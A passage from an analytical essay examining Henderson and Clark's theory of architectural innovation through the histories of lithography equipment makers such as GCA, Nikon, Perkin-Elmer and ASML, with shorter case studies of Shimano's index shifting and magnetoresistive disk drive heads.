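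Heim never mentioned proximity printing. Henderson and Clark could reply that someone who shared Kasper's habits of thought would probably overlook it. But Heim would also have left it out if it had mattered little to the company's fortunes, so the omission doesn't support either side.

After Kasper, Heim went to Cobilt, which had sold more contact aligners than anyone but won less than 1% of scanner sales. Henderson and Clark don't tell Cobilt's story, although it looks like a natural test of their theory. Heim's explanation was that Cobilt tried to do too much with too little knowledge or money, moving from contact aligners into projection aligners, wafer-handling tracks and probers. Within three months of joining, he had to tell a Japanese customer that Cobilt could not make a tool it had already sold and would buy them a competitor's instead. Cobilt was in trouble, but its engineers may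 have understood the product perfectly well.

### Perkin-Elmer's forecast

Perkin-Elmer led the industry in the late 1970s with its scanners but lost the lead when chip makers moved to steppers in the early 1980s. According to Henderson and Clark, its engineers compared the two technologies and correctly forecast how far each component would improve. They did not foresee that better resists and better lenses together would give the stepper a decisive advantage.

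The forecast would be a clear example of good component knowledge alongside poor architectural knowledge, but Henderson and Clark give it only two sentences. They don't reproduce it, date it or say how far wrong it was.

Perkin-Elmer was not alone in doubting steppers. In SEMI's *Oral History of Dennosuke (Dennis) Uchida* (2012), Uchida, who worked for GCA's Japanese distributor, recalls that steppers were hard to sell at first. They were slow because they exposed a wafer one small area at a time, and chip makers could still get fairly good yields on 64-kilobit memory chips with older aligners. Steppers became the main tool only with 256-kilobit chips, after GCA and its rivals had made them much faster. Chip makers had no scanner business to protect and no scanner-design routines to mislead them, yet many reached the same verdict as Perkin-Elmer. That verdict was probably reasonable in the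 late 1970s. Perkin-Elmer's failure to catch up after the evidence changed needs more explanation.

Chip History's *GCA*, a page on a website about chip-making equipment, blames Perkin-Elmer's demise on a failed attempt to reinvent the projection aligner. It adds that the stepper first drew the industry's attention with its fine resolution, but won customers because it placed one layer over another accurately. Perkin-Elmer kept refining its old architecture while customers moved to a new one, which fits Henderson and Clark's theory but could also have been a deliberate bet on a product that was still selling well. According to figures Pieczulewski reproduces, Perkin-Elmer was still the world's largest lithography supplier in 1982, with 32.6% of sales, but by 1989 its successor, SVGL, had 5.8%.

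### GCA and Nikon

GCA's stepper came from a related business. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Griff Resor* (2011), a GCA engineer describes how the company's David W. Mann division began with precision machines for measuring aerial photographs and star plates, and later sold equipment for making masks, including the photo repeater. Uchida described the stepper as a photo repeater with an alignment system added.

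Nikon took a similar route. Shoichiro Yoshida, who led the design of its first stepper, says in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida* that the lens technology came from products for printers, and the mechanical parts and controls came from measuring machines. Nikon had also sold lenses to GCA for its photo repeaters. Both accounts support Henderson and Clark's claim that these entrants won mainly by arranging familiar components in a new way.

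Nikon overtook GCA with a second-generation stepper. Henderson and Clark report that GCA, like Kasper, at first called its rival's machine a copy. Even after GCA recognized the threat, it could not build a competitive machine. Its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and the communication channels between departments followed the layout of the first-generation stepper. They could push each component to its limits but struggled to work out why Nikon's machine performed better. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding how components interacted in this way.

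The charge of copying had some basis, however. Pieczulewski quotes an account in which Nikon took a GCA stepper apart, learned from it and built a prototype that was "a very lousy machine". Japanese chip makers put the prototype in a factory next to GCA's machine, compared the two over three or four years and helped Nikon improve it. But Uchida did not think Nikon had tried to copy. Henderson and Clark don't say which Nikon machine GCA's staff examined. If it was an early one, the staff may have described it accurately but then failed to follow what Nikon did next.

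Yoshida remembered three selling points for Nikon's stepper: a larger exposure area, a laser interferometer that measured position to 0.1 microns, and automatic alignment. GCA's and other early steppers reduced the mask image tenfold and exposed an area of 10 by 10 millimeters. Nikon's reduced it fivefold and exposed 15 by 15 millimeters, 2.25 times the area. The list doesn't show how much of Nikon's advantage came from the components and how much from the links between them, although the three points sound like better components. They were points to put to customers, who don't need to know how a machine fits together, and the arithmetic above shows that a larger field isn't worth much unless the light source keeps up.

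### Lenses, service and the slump

Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other factors contributed to the losses of all three companies, but they don't name those factors for Perkin-Elmer or GCA. People who worked in the industry do, and for GCA they usually mention lenses first.

Carl Zeiss in Germany was almost GCA's only lens supplier until GCA acquired Tropel, an American lens maker. Uchida considered this dependence the main reason for GCA's decline. Zeiss could supply enough good lenses while GCA was building a few steppers, but GCA had trouble getting lenses of uniform quality once it needed many. Yoshida likewise told SEMI that the United States had excellent makers of special optics for satellites but none suited to volume production. By September 1987 Zeiss held a warrant to buy 500,000 GCA shares, according to GCA Corporation's *Registration Agreement* (1987).

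Both men had reason to see it this way, since Uchida had sold GCA's machines in Japan and Yoshida's company made its own lenses. But they were on opposite sides of the market and still agreed that optics were the weak point.

The lens supply explanation only partly competes with the architectural one. Variation between lenses is a component problem that GCA would have had however well its departments talked to each other. But Henderson and Clark identify the relationship between the lens and the mechanical system as the critical link in a second-generation stepper. Nikon made both and could adjust either to suit the other, while GCA had to coordinate with a separate lens maker overseas. Relying on an outside supplier could have caused both the uneven lenses and slow learning about how the lens and the machine affected each other.

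Pieczulewski reproduces a former GCA executive's account from *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries* (Fletcher and Puffert, 1991), a report for the US International Trade Commission. The executive recalled that by 1980 Japanese users were finding GCA's stepper unreliable, slow and hard to operate, and began to set their own performance standards. By this account, GCA knew about the problem but believed that a machine good enough for American chip makers should be good enough for Japanese ones, and it put its effort into fixing breakdowns instead of removing their causes. Uchida added that Japanese suppliers had a big advantage in maintenance and could discuss problems with chip engineers in their own language.

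GCA's managers kept judging the stepper by standards that had worked before, which resembles an information filter. But their mistake, as perhaps at RCA, was about customers rather than links between parts. The side-by-side trials may connect the two kinds of mistake, because a chip maker that runs a stepper every day sees how the whole machine behaves, including faults that no component department would find. Nikon received that information for years and acted on it, while GCA seems to have discounted much of what it heard.

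The customers were also changing. World sales of lithography equipment rose from $415 million in 1982 to $1.2 billion in 1989, according to Pieczulewski, while American suppliers' sales fell from $240 million to $215 million. Much of the growth was in Japan. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography* links Nikon's and Canon's rise to the dominance of Japanese memory-chip makers. Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* attributes those chip makers' success to circumstances, prominently demand from chip buyers, rather than to a superior industrial system. On this view, Nikon benefited from being close to the fastest-growing customers.

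The Japanese government helped too, though less than American politicians feared. A research consortium it set up in 1976 ordered Nikon's first stepper. Canon also built a prototype projection aligner for the consortium, which paid only about a fifth to a quarter of the development cost. Pieczulewski argues that the consortium's specifications were worth more than its money, because both companies learned from them what five large customers would want.

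Shipments, employment and profits then all fell in a mid-1980s slump, according to survey data in the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Semiconductor Wafer Processing Equipment Industry*. When an interviewer suggested to Yoshida that GCA's managers had paid too little attention to the chip industry's cycles, he agreed that reading the cycles was very important but said that Nikon had the same problem. The timing also suggests that the slump did not start GCA's decline, because by 1984 Nikon already had 60% of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30%. The slump could still have finished off a weakened GCA, making its fall steeper than its engineering alone would have caused.

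Together, these explanations account for much of GCA's decline, and the study doesn't establish how much architectural knowledge contributed. They explain much less about the earlier changes of leader. Perkin-Elmer took the lead from American firms and lost it to another American firm, so Japanese demand, language and government contracts can't explain either event. GCA also overtook Perkin-Elmer while buying its lenses from abroad. An explanation of the whole sequence has to involve something the successive losers shared, and difficulty with a new architecture is a plausible candidate.

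Canon fits that explanation poorly. It had been in the business since 1970, according to a company brochure (Canon 2020), and it led in proximity aligners. It then took 21% of cumulative scanner sales, after a legal fight with Perkin-Elmer that ended in royalty payments, according to Chip History's *Canon*. It entered the stepper market in the early 1980s, and by 1989 it was the world's second-largest lithography supplier, with 24.1% of sales to Nikon's 37.9%. Canon never led the industry overall, but it survived architectural changes that ruined its competitors. Henderson and Clark don't explain why its old routines harmed it so little.

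## Later evidence from lithography: statistical tests and the rise of ASML

An established firm can lose the market for a new generation of machines because it spent too little on developing one, or because it spent plenty but built a poor machine. The histories of Kasper and GCA suggest the second explanation, but two histories can't rule out low spending across the industry. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested both explanations statistically using data from the aligner field study.

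### Too little research, or poor research

The low-spending explanation comes from economics. A firm that already sells a product gains less from replacing it than an entrant would, because the new product takes sales from the old one. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year from its old machine, and a new machine would earn 15 but make the old one worthless. Developing the new machine is worth 5 a year to the incumbent and 15 to an entrant, so the entrant has more reason to spend.

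With small improvements, the incumbent can have the stronger incentive to invest. Suppose an entrant with a slightly better machine would earn 4, and its competition would cut the incumbent's profit from 10 to 5. If the incumbent made the improvement itself, it would earn 11. The incumbent therefore has 6 at stake, the difference between 11 and 5, while the entrant has only 4. The economic theory therefore predicts that incumbents will spend more than entrants on incremental innovation and less on radical innovation.

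Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2013) explain in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* that economists call an innovation radical if buyers prefer it as a substitute for the old product, whereas organization theorists call it radical if it makes a firm's technical skills obsolete. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, a volunteer-written summary of Henderson's paper, all of the innovations in her data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense. If so, cannibalization can't explain why incumbents did worse with some of them than with others.

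The field study's cost figures make it possible to separate the two explanations. In simplified form, a project's sales are *S* = *θR*, where *R* is research spending and *θ* is the sales each dollar of research brings in. Sales figures alone can't show whether low sales came from a low *R* or a low *θ*.

Henderson found that incumbents invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when incumbents tried to exploit radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than entrants'. She also showed that studying incentives alone can mislead, because an incumbent that expects little from its research will probably spend less on it, and an economist who sees only the budget may blame cannibalization.

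Henderson and Clark would expect low productivity from a firm that designs a new machine with old habits, but another finding fits their theory less well. In a passage that Wu and colleagues quote, Henderson concludes that incumbents seem to have "rationally anticipated less productive research efforts" on innovations that were radical for their organizations, and so invested no more than entrants. In the 1990 account, managers mistook a new architecture for a routine extension of the old one, so they would have expected their research to go as well as usual. Perhaps they could tell that these projects were going badly without knowing why, but the finding suggests that incumbents were more aware of their difficulties than Kasper's story implies.

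The study also isn't an independent test of the 1990 theory, because it covers the same firms and Henderson knew which had lost before she ran the statistics. Sales per research dollar can fall for reasons unrelated to design. If Japanese chip makers preferred suppliers who spoke their language, an American firm's research would look unproductive even if its machine was good.

Incumbents in other industries have also spent heavily on a new technology and done badly with it. Polaroid, for example, was putting 42% of its research money into digital imaging by 1989. Wu and colleagues suggest that an incumbent may understand the product and still deliberately choose a less promising version of the new technology because it suits the firm's existing factories, dealers and sales force. After the cash-register maker NCR bought a computer company in the 1950s, headquarters pressed the acquired company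 to design a machine that used decimal arithmetic because talk of binary machines scared the salesmen.

That explanation probably matters less in lithography. Adner and Kapoor (2008) point out in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* that existing customers bought every new kind of lithography machine, and that sales forces, factories, brands and service departments kept their value throughout.

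### Nine generations of machines

Adner and Kapoor extended the record to 2005, by which time the industry had gone through nine generations. They obtained sales data on all 33 firms that had ever sold a lithography machine. Most of the data came from the consulting firm VLSI Research, and Henderson supplied the figures for contact aligners. They found that whether a firm benefits from entering a new generation early depends on who else has to innovate.

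They distinguish components, which the manufacturer builds into the machine, from complements, which the customer has to combine with it. Their example is the Airbus A380. Its engines are components, and Airbus can't deliver the aircraft without them. Enlarged airport terminals are complements, and an airline can own an A380 without them but can't make full use of it. In lithography, the main components are the light source and the lens, and the main complements are the mask and the resist.

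To measure how much innovation each generation required outside the machine maker's own design work, they searched the trade journal Solid State Technology for articles about technical problems with the source, lens, mask or resist, published no later than five years after the generation's first machine went on sale. They found 56 articles covering 78 problems. The counts agreed closely with what more than thirty industry experts had told them, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92 for the four elements.

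The count was zero for proximity aligners and 13 for the 248-nanometer stepper of the 1980s, which required a laser, a new resist, and new lens and mask materials. This supports Henderson and Clark's view that the proximity aligner rearranged familiar parts, using technical evidence that doesn't depend on which firms won. The scanner and the first stepper had five each, including problems with new lens systems, so they were less purely architectural.

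The main estimates come from 676 yearly observations of firms' market shares within a generation. The model predicts the logarithm of market share, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the share by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. A firm's predicted share was about 14% smaller for each year it delayed entering a generation (*b* = −0.146), about 46% smaller if it had sold an earlier generation (*b* = −0.609), and about 50% larger if it made its own lenses (*b* = 0.406).

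The large penalty for incumbents is weaker support for Henderson and Clark than it seems. It is an average over all nine generations, and Adner and Kapoor don't estimate whether incumbents did worse in the architectural ones. They also had no measure of how hard the machine itself was to design, which is where changes in the links between components would appear.

Luck could also produce part of the penalty. The model includes a separate term for each firm, so the estimate comes largely from comparing a firm's later generations with its first. Firms that started badly probably tended to leave the industry, so those that stayed would have started unusually well. Their performance would normally decline somewhat afterward, even if their organizations had no trouble with new architectures.

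The result for lenses bears more directly on whether separate suppliers can cope with a redesign. If making its own lenses helps a firm learn how the lens and the rest of the machine affect each other, the benefit should be greatest early in a generation, when those links are new. Adner and Kapoor found that it grew with time. In their full model, the effect of making lenses on the logarithm of market share is

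−0.205 + 0.041*t*,

where *t* is the generation's age in years. This is zero at year 5, and by year 15 it corresponds to a share about 50% larger. The early disadvantage is too imprecise to take seriously, but there is no sign of an early advantage.

Adner and Kapoor had predicted this pattern for a different reason. At first, the main uncertainty is whether anyone can make the new lens, and owning a lens factory doesn't remove it. Later the technology becomes more predictable, but a supplier can still use its position to renegotiate the price, a risk that firms avoid by making their own lenses. On this account, integration protected firms from their suppliers more than it helped them understand the machine. But only a few firms made their own lenses, and they had chosen to do so, so the estimate may partly reflect other strengths they shared.

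Early entry helped a firm most when components were difficult and complements were easy. With lens and source problems one standard deviation above average and mask and resist problems one below, the estimates imply that a firm lost about 27% of its share for each year it delayed. In the reverse case, it lost almost none. Adner and Kapoor's explanation is that difficult components give the early firm more to learn and are hard to copy, whereas difficult complements keep customers from using the machine, which gives rivals time to catch up. Even a machine maker that made no mistakes of its own therefore still depended on resist and mask companies it didn't control.

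### The predicted limits of optical lithography

Industry experts made a related mistake. For more than a decade from 1977, they predicted that lithography machines using light would soon reach a physical limit and be replaced by machines using X-rays or electron beams. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) reconstructs the calculation behind this prediction to find out why it was wrong.

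The experts calculated the smallest printable feature from the wavelength λ and the numerical aperture *NA*:

resolution = *k*λ/*NA*,

where *k* depends on the resist, the quality of the optics and the rest of the printing process. In 1977 the experts took *k* to be about 1 and *NA* to be at most 0.167. The lamps of the time produced light of 0.436 microns, which gives 0.436/0.167, or about 2.6 microns. The shortest optical wavelength they thought practical was 0.240 microns, which gives about 1.44. Henderson calls this wavelength the i-line, but Adner and Kapoor put the i-line at 0.365 microns, which would have given a limit of 2.2. The reasoning is the same with either figure.

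The value 0.167 looked like a fact about optics, and for one kind of machine it nearly was. Scanners, which dominated the market in the late 1970s, used mirrors, and it was very difficult to raise the aperture of a mirror system any further. But the figure also depended on what chip makers needed. Chip makers wanted the depth of focus, about 0.5λ/*NA*², to be at least three times the resolution:

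0.5λ/*NA*² ≥ 3λ/*NA*.

The wavelength cancels, leaving *NA* ≤ 0.5/3, or about 0.167. So a larger lens seemed pointless even if someone could build it, because wafers would go out of focus too easily.

Every part of this argument then changed. Steppers replaced mirrors with glass lenses, which could have much larger apertures. Nikon and Canon made advances in lens design that Western firms took some years to match. Chip makers learned to control focus so well that by the early 1990s the leading ones needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists, masks and process control brought *k* down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory.

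By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical machines to lose their leading role within three or four years. That forecast was also wrong. Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* lists a machine that the Dutch company ASML introduced in 2004, with an aperture of 0.93 and a resolution of 0.065 microns. Its laser had a wavelength of 0.193 microns, so *k* must have been about 0.31.

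| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | *NA* | *k* | Resolution (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, existing lamps | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 1977, shortest practical wavelength | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| The same wavelength with a larger lens | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the best laboratory *k* | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| ASML machine of 2004 | 0.193 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.065 |

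Between the second row and the last, the wavelength fell by only a fifth, while the resolution improved 22-fold. Almost all of that improvement came from the two numbers the experts had treated as fixed.

Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had made people take the rest of the system for granted, so they mistook current performance for a physical limit. This resembles the hidden architectural knowledge of the 1990 theory. The mistake was expensive, with IBM alone investing more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have had to print features of 0.1 microns to replace optical machines.

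Still, the example supports only part of the theory. The whole industry shared the mistake, so a firm's particular departments and meetings can't be the main cause. The mistake also led people to underrate the established technology, and a firm that ignored the forecasts and kept improving optical machines did well. Some of the error was ordinary ignorance about components, since nobody could be sure in 1977 that lens designers would make such advances. The focus requirement is the best evidence of a hidden assumption, because it came from how customers worked, which they could change once they had a reason to.

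### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

Nikon and Canon benefited from those larger lenses and together held about three-quarters of the world market until the mid-1990s. Then they lost their lead to ASML. People from the electronics company Philips had founded ASML in 1984, and in 1990 it still had less than 10% of the market. Chuma and Aoshima, in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, give the following shares:

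| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| 1997 | 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 1999 | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| 2000 | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| First half of 2002 | 45% | 31% | 20% |

Some of the last increase came from ASML's purchase of an American rival, Silicon Valley Group. The purchase would have raised ASML's share in 2000 from 30% to 37%.

ASML's rise seems to contradict the expectation that divided suppliers lose to integrated ones. Nikon and Canon designed and made their own lenses, stages and alignment systems. ASML bought its lenses from Zeiss and its stages from Philips, and its assembly plants added less than 10% of a machine's value. All three companies bought their light sources from other firms.

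Many people in the industry credited ASML's success to this outsourcing and to a modular design that made it possible. Chuma and Aoshima interviewed engineers and managers at all three companies, mostly in 2000 and 2001, and came to doubt that explanation.

Their first reason is that ASML's suppliers were hardly independent. Zeiss sold lithography lenses only to ASML, and the two companies regularly exchanged scientists and engineers. A former head of Zeiss sat on ASML's supervisory board. Many of ASML's employees had come from Philips, whose laboratories were a few kilometers away and worked with ASML from the early stages of each new machine. Chuma concludes that if one counts ASML, Philips and Zeiss as a single group, the formal difference between ASML and its Japanese rivals almost disappears.

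ASML's own systems engineers also set the specifications of the whole machine in response to chip makers' demands, and then integrated the units. ASML wrote the software that coordinated the units, while suppliers wrote the software that ran each one. This made ASML a systems integrator, a firm that buys many components but keeps the knowledge needed to design and change the whole product.

The machine was not truly modular either, although a customer could pull out the wafer stage for cleaning and put it back, and the machine would recalibrate itself in about 30 minutes. The finished machine had to be more accurate than anyone could make its parts, so good parts did not guarantee a good machine. After four to ten days of assembly, ASML's staff spent 20 to 30 days finding the right settings for each machine, and about as long again at the customer's factory. Nikon needed 40 to 60 days for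 the settings and 30 to 50 at the customer's factory. Japanese chip makers told Chuma and Aoshima that by the time of the interviews, ASML no longer had an advantage in production time.

A Canon engineer estimated that 90% of the know-how his department used to solve problems in this fine-tuning consisted of rules of thumb drawn from measurements, and that engineers had a theoretical understanding of only the other 10%. When Canon moved from steppers to a new kind of scanner, most of these rules stopped working.

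The interview is good evidence for the 1990 theory because in it someone who was dealing with the problem at the time describes architectural knowledge becoming obsolete. The machine was the step-and-scan system, which moves the mask and the wafer in exact synchrony and exposes the wafer through only the best part of the lens. Adner and Kapoor classify it as an architectural innovation that combines the old scanner with the stepper.

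ASML seems to have made this change easier by spreading it out. It kept the machine body it introduced in 1991 through the rest of the decade, and normally added only one or two new functions at a time. Its last steppers already reduced the mask image fourfold, so it could keep that reduction when it began making scanners. Nikon and Canon changed the reduction and introduced scanning together, so they had to redesign the lens and the stages at once. Chuma and Aoshima describe this design work as very complex, but don't estimate how much time or market share the two firms lost because of it.

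The competitive history of the step-and-scan system is less favorable to the theory. Silicon Valley Group pioneered the system in the 248-nanometer generation but didn't win the market with it. The technology came from its predecessor, Perkin-Elmer, which had led in scanners twenty years earlier. ASML, Nikon and Canon had all sold steppers before they sold scanners, so leadership passed from one incumbent to another, and the 1990 theory doesn't predict which incumbent will adapt best.

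### Links outside the machine

Chuma and Aoshima think the important difference was how ASML worked with companies that supplied other parts of the chip-printing process. By the mid-1990s, chip makers were trying to print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they used. They had to distort the pattern on the mask in advance, or send light through it at an angle, so that diffraction would produce the intended shape. The result depended on how the machine, the mask, the resist and the chip maker's process affected each other, and no single company provided all of them.

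ASML could learn about these interactions at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium where it installed most of its prototypes. A 1999 project there on 193-nanometer lithography brought together ASML, five resist makers, 13 researchers from five chip makers including Intel and Texas Instruments, and companies that made other process equipment. Resist makers could test new materials on ASML's latest machine, and ASML learned how the machine behaved with them.

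Nikon and Canon had nothing equivalent. They had long relationships with individual chip makers, but their Japanese customers guarded their processes closely. A research executive at Canon said that until about the mid-1990s, makers of lithography machines knew "almost nothing about what was happening inside the clean room" unless a customer had a serious problem. Both firms were well organized to discover links inside the machine but much less able to discover links between the machine and everything around it.

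Chuma supports this with a count of papers presented at the industry's main technical conference. From the mid-1990s, ASML, Philips and Zeiss increasingly published with chip makers and suppliers of tools and materials, while Nikon and Canon still published mostly on their own. But joint papers are only a rough sign of joint work, and a company that is winning may attract more partners.

Chuma also argues that dividing a machine into modules can help people discover how its parts interact. He calls this "interim modularity." Even an imperfect division gives engineers from different companies a shared picture of the machine while they are still designing it. ASML's control software had grown to more than ten million lines, and researchers who analyzed it guessed that 20 to 30 percent of the code cut across module boundaries. ASML and Dutch universities used formal diagrams and simulations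 to keep track of such dependencies. Chuma's argument counters Henderson and Clark's worry that a firm's divisions would hide links between parts, but the evidence is thin. He found no sign that Nikon or Canon used the same methods, though they may have had their own.

Part of the change has simpler explanations. Nikon and Canon had better lenses until the mid-1990s, when new measuring instruments made it easier for any lens maker to find and correct flaws, and the two firms' advantage largely disappeared. ASML sold well to Taiwan's contract chip makers, particularly TSMC, which had ties to Philips, and it held about half of the Taiwanese market from the mid-1990s. Meanwhile, Japan's chip makers, the main customers of Nikon and Canon, were in decline.

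Chuma tried to separate this decline from other causes by analyzing yearly market shares from 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share rose and fell with Japan's position in the chip market. After allowing for that, Nikon's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) were still about 30% lower from 1998 onward, when machines using deep ultraviolet light became dominant, while ASML's were about 50% higher. The analysis has at most 18 yearly observations for each company, and the variable for deep ultraviolet light marks only a date, so it would also pick up anything else that changed around 1998. The analysis shows that Japan's decline is probably not the full explanation, but it can't show that collaboration explains the rest.

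### Dual stages and immersion

ASML's best-known redesign of the period, the TWINSCAN, came too late to explain most of the company's rise. The machine has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. It went on sale at the end of 2000, when ASML had already doubled its market share. The specifications that Chuma collected don't show a lasting lead for ASML either. ASML offered a resolution of 0.1 microns in 2001, a year before Canon and Nikon, but all three offered 0.08 microns in 2003, and Canon and Nikon listed more wafers an hour.

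Nikon also held patents on some of the relevant ideas. It sued ASML, claiming that the TWINSCAN infringed seven of them, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay $147 million in license fees. Several of the patents covered ways to control scanning and to keep the moving stages from shaking the rest of the machine. Those methods concern links between components, so Nikon understood more than the individual parts.

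Immersion scanners came later still. They keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometer light to about 134 nanometers and allows a numerical aperture above 1. The industry had expected to move to 157-nanometer lasers, which Chuma and Aoshima discuss as the next generation. Chip makers adopted immersion instead, so once again forecasters had concentrated on the light source and treated the gap between lens and wafer as fixed. The water created new links between components, since the stage had to move quickly without leaving drops behind and the resist had to withstand contact with water. Immersion may have widened ASML's lead, but ASML was already ahead when these machines entered production.

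ASML later became the only company to sell machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. These machines need a new kind of light source and use mirrors instead of lenses. Because they changed the core ideas behind the components as well as the links between them, ASML's monopoly is a weak test of the theory of architectural innovation.

ASML's rise contradicts the simple prediction that a company that makes all its own parts will handle a new architecture better than one that buys them. It is easier to reconcile with Henderson and Clark's reasoning, which concerns what a company's people can learn about the links that matter. By the 1990s, many of those links ran between companies. But this interpretation came after the outcome was known, and it would be easy to explain any winner by finding a link it understood better.

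The comparison with GCA is more useful, because GCA also bought its lenses from Zeiss. So did Hitachi, which left the market in 1994, so buying lenses from outside didn't guarantee success. ASML had an exclusive supplier, shared engineers and a staff responsible for the whole machine, and it was also lucky that Zeiss's lenses were catching up with Nikon's at the time. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages, and none shows what happens when specialized suppliers face a redesign and no company is responsible for the whole product.

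## Industries of specialized suppliers that faced an integrated redesign

In the early 1980s, a bicycle maker could buy its gear shifter from one firm and its chain from another. Any supplier's part worked with any other's, so no supplier had to understand the whole drivetrain. Within about five years, one supplier, Shimano, had ended this interchangeability. Fixson and Park reconstruct the change in *The Power of Integrality* (2007), using trade magazines, a repair handbook, a database of bicycle models and interviews.

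### Index shifting

The study covers six bicycle parts: the shifter (the lever the rider moves to change gear), the derailleur (which pushes the chain sideways), the freewheel (which carries the sprockets), the chain, the hub and the brake lever. More than 50 firms made these parts, and over half of them made three or fewer of the six. In 1984, only 5.6% of new road models had all six parts from one supplier, and about half had parts from four or more suppliers.

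To change gear, a rider moved the lever until the chain sat properly on the next sprocket. In 1985 Shimano introduced index shifting, in which the lever clicks into preset positions. Suppose each click pulls the cable by a length *p*, the derailleur moves the chain sideways by *r* for each unit of cable, and the sprockets are a distance *s* apart. The gears work only if

*rp* = *s*.

With the old lever, the rider set *p* by feel at every shift, so one firm could choose *r* and another could choose *s*. With preset clicks, errors add up, so a chain that moves 0.3 millimeters too little per click is 1.5 millimeters off after five. Riders had, in effect, been correcting mismatches between different suppliers' parts, and replacing that correction with preset clicks required someone to design the parts together.

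Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain as a set, and they no longer worked with other firms' parts. In 1989 it added the hub, with a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedaling hard. The core ideas behind the parts hardly changed, so the redesign is close to a pure architectural innovation.

Shimano introduced index shifting in its most expensive road set and had extended it to a low-priced one by 1987. The share of new road models with its indexed sets rose from 3% in 1985 to 57% in 1990, when 78% of mountain bike models also had them. By then, 94% of road and mountain bike models had all six parts from a single supplier. These figures count models in a magazine's database, not bicycles sold, but the change is too large for that difference to matter much.

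SunTour, which had been slightly ahead of Shimano in the early 1980s, introduced its own index shifting in 1986, and two other firms followed in 1987. Their systems took several years to catch up in performance, partly because it was hard to tell where Shimano's advantage came from. SunTour already made all six parts, yet by 1988 it had 14% of mountain bike models and Shimano had 77%. Small firms either sought alliances and joint ventures or left the industry.

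Fixson and Park conclude that a firm probably needs to make a broad range of parts before it can invent a redesign like index shifting. Shimano made a broad range, as did the rivals that survived. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one innovator, and SunTour's case shows that a broad range was not enough. Fixson and Park also don't report what the specialists thought at the time, so we can't tell whether a chain maker failed to foresee index shifting or foresaw it but couldn't make the other three parts.

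Their own data suggest that understanding the redesign would not have saved every specialist. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. For road bicycles it changed as follows:

| Part | In Shimano's redesign? | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
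| Shifter | Yes | 2,670 | 4,420 | 4,200 |
| Derailleur | Yes | 2,660 | 4,420 | 4,220 |
| Freewheel | Yes | 2,700 | 4,170 | 4,180 |
| Chain | Yes | 1,700 | 3,260 | 4,190 |
| Hub | From 1990 | 1,150 | 2,400 | 4,150 |
| Brake lever | No | 1,800 | 3,250 | 4,210 |

Fixson and Park included the brake lever as a control, and in their measurements braking stayed separate from the other functions throughout. Yet the brake lever market became concentrated at almost exactly the same pace as the chain market. Bicycle makers were probably also buying complete sets for commercial reasons, such as a discount or the convenience of a single order. A firm that made only brake levers could therefore have lost its customers even if it understood index shifting perfectly.

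Fixson and Park looked for commercial explanations. They found that the three main firms bought similar amounts of advertising in the leading American cycling magazine and all sold sets across the price range. Neither check would reveal a discount for buying the full set. The growing popularity of mountain bikes clearly helped Shimano, because their riders especially valued being able to change gear without taking a hand off the handlebar. Shimano also clearly benefited from giving dealers the special tools for free and sending technicians to train them.

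A few years earlier, Shimano had tried the same strategy and failed. In the early 1980s it brought out sets of incompatible parts designed for better aerodynamics. Most customers saw no value in them, and dealers resented having to buy special tools. Shimano went back to interchangeable parts. The company and its range of products were the same in both attempts, so the outcomes differed mostly because of whether customers wanted what the integrated design offered and how Shimano treated its dealers.

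### Disk drive heads

A disk drive stores data as magnetic patterns on a spinning disk, and a part called the head reads and writes them. Older heads were inductive and worked like tiny electromagnets. Independent firms such as Applied Magnetics and Read-Rite sold heads to drive makers. In 1990 IBM began shipping drives with a magnetoresistive head, which reads the disk with a thin strip whose electrical resistance changes with the magnetic field. According to the Computer History Museum's *1990*, such a head can produce a much stronger signal than an inductive head of the same size, which allows denser storage.

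The strip can't write data, so each head still needed an inductive element beside it. David McKendrick's *Hard Disk Drives*, a chapter published by the National Research Council in 1999, adds that the new heads required matching changes in the disks and electronics. A firm could no longer improve the head alone. The change crossed the old interfaces between components, but it was not an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense because the core idea of the head had changed too.

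In *The Modularity Trap*, Chesbrough and Kusunoki (1999) named the danger that firms organized around separate parts face when a new technology makes those parts interdependent again. In *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity*, Chesbrough (2005) argues from research on disk drives that this mismatch between a firm's organization and its technology is hard to correct, and that the firm's habits can make it worse.

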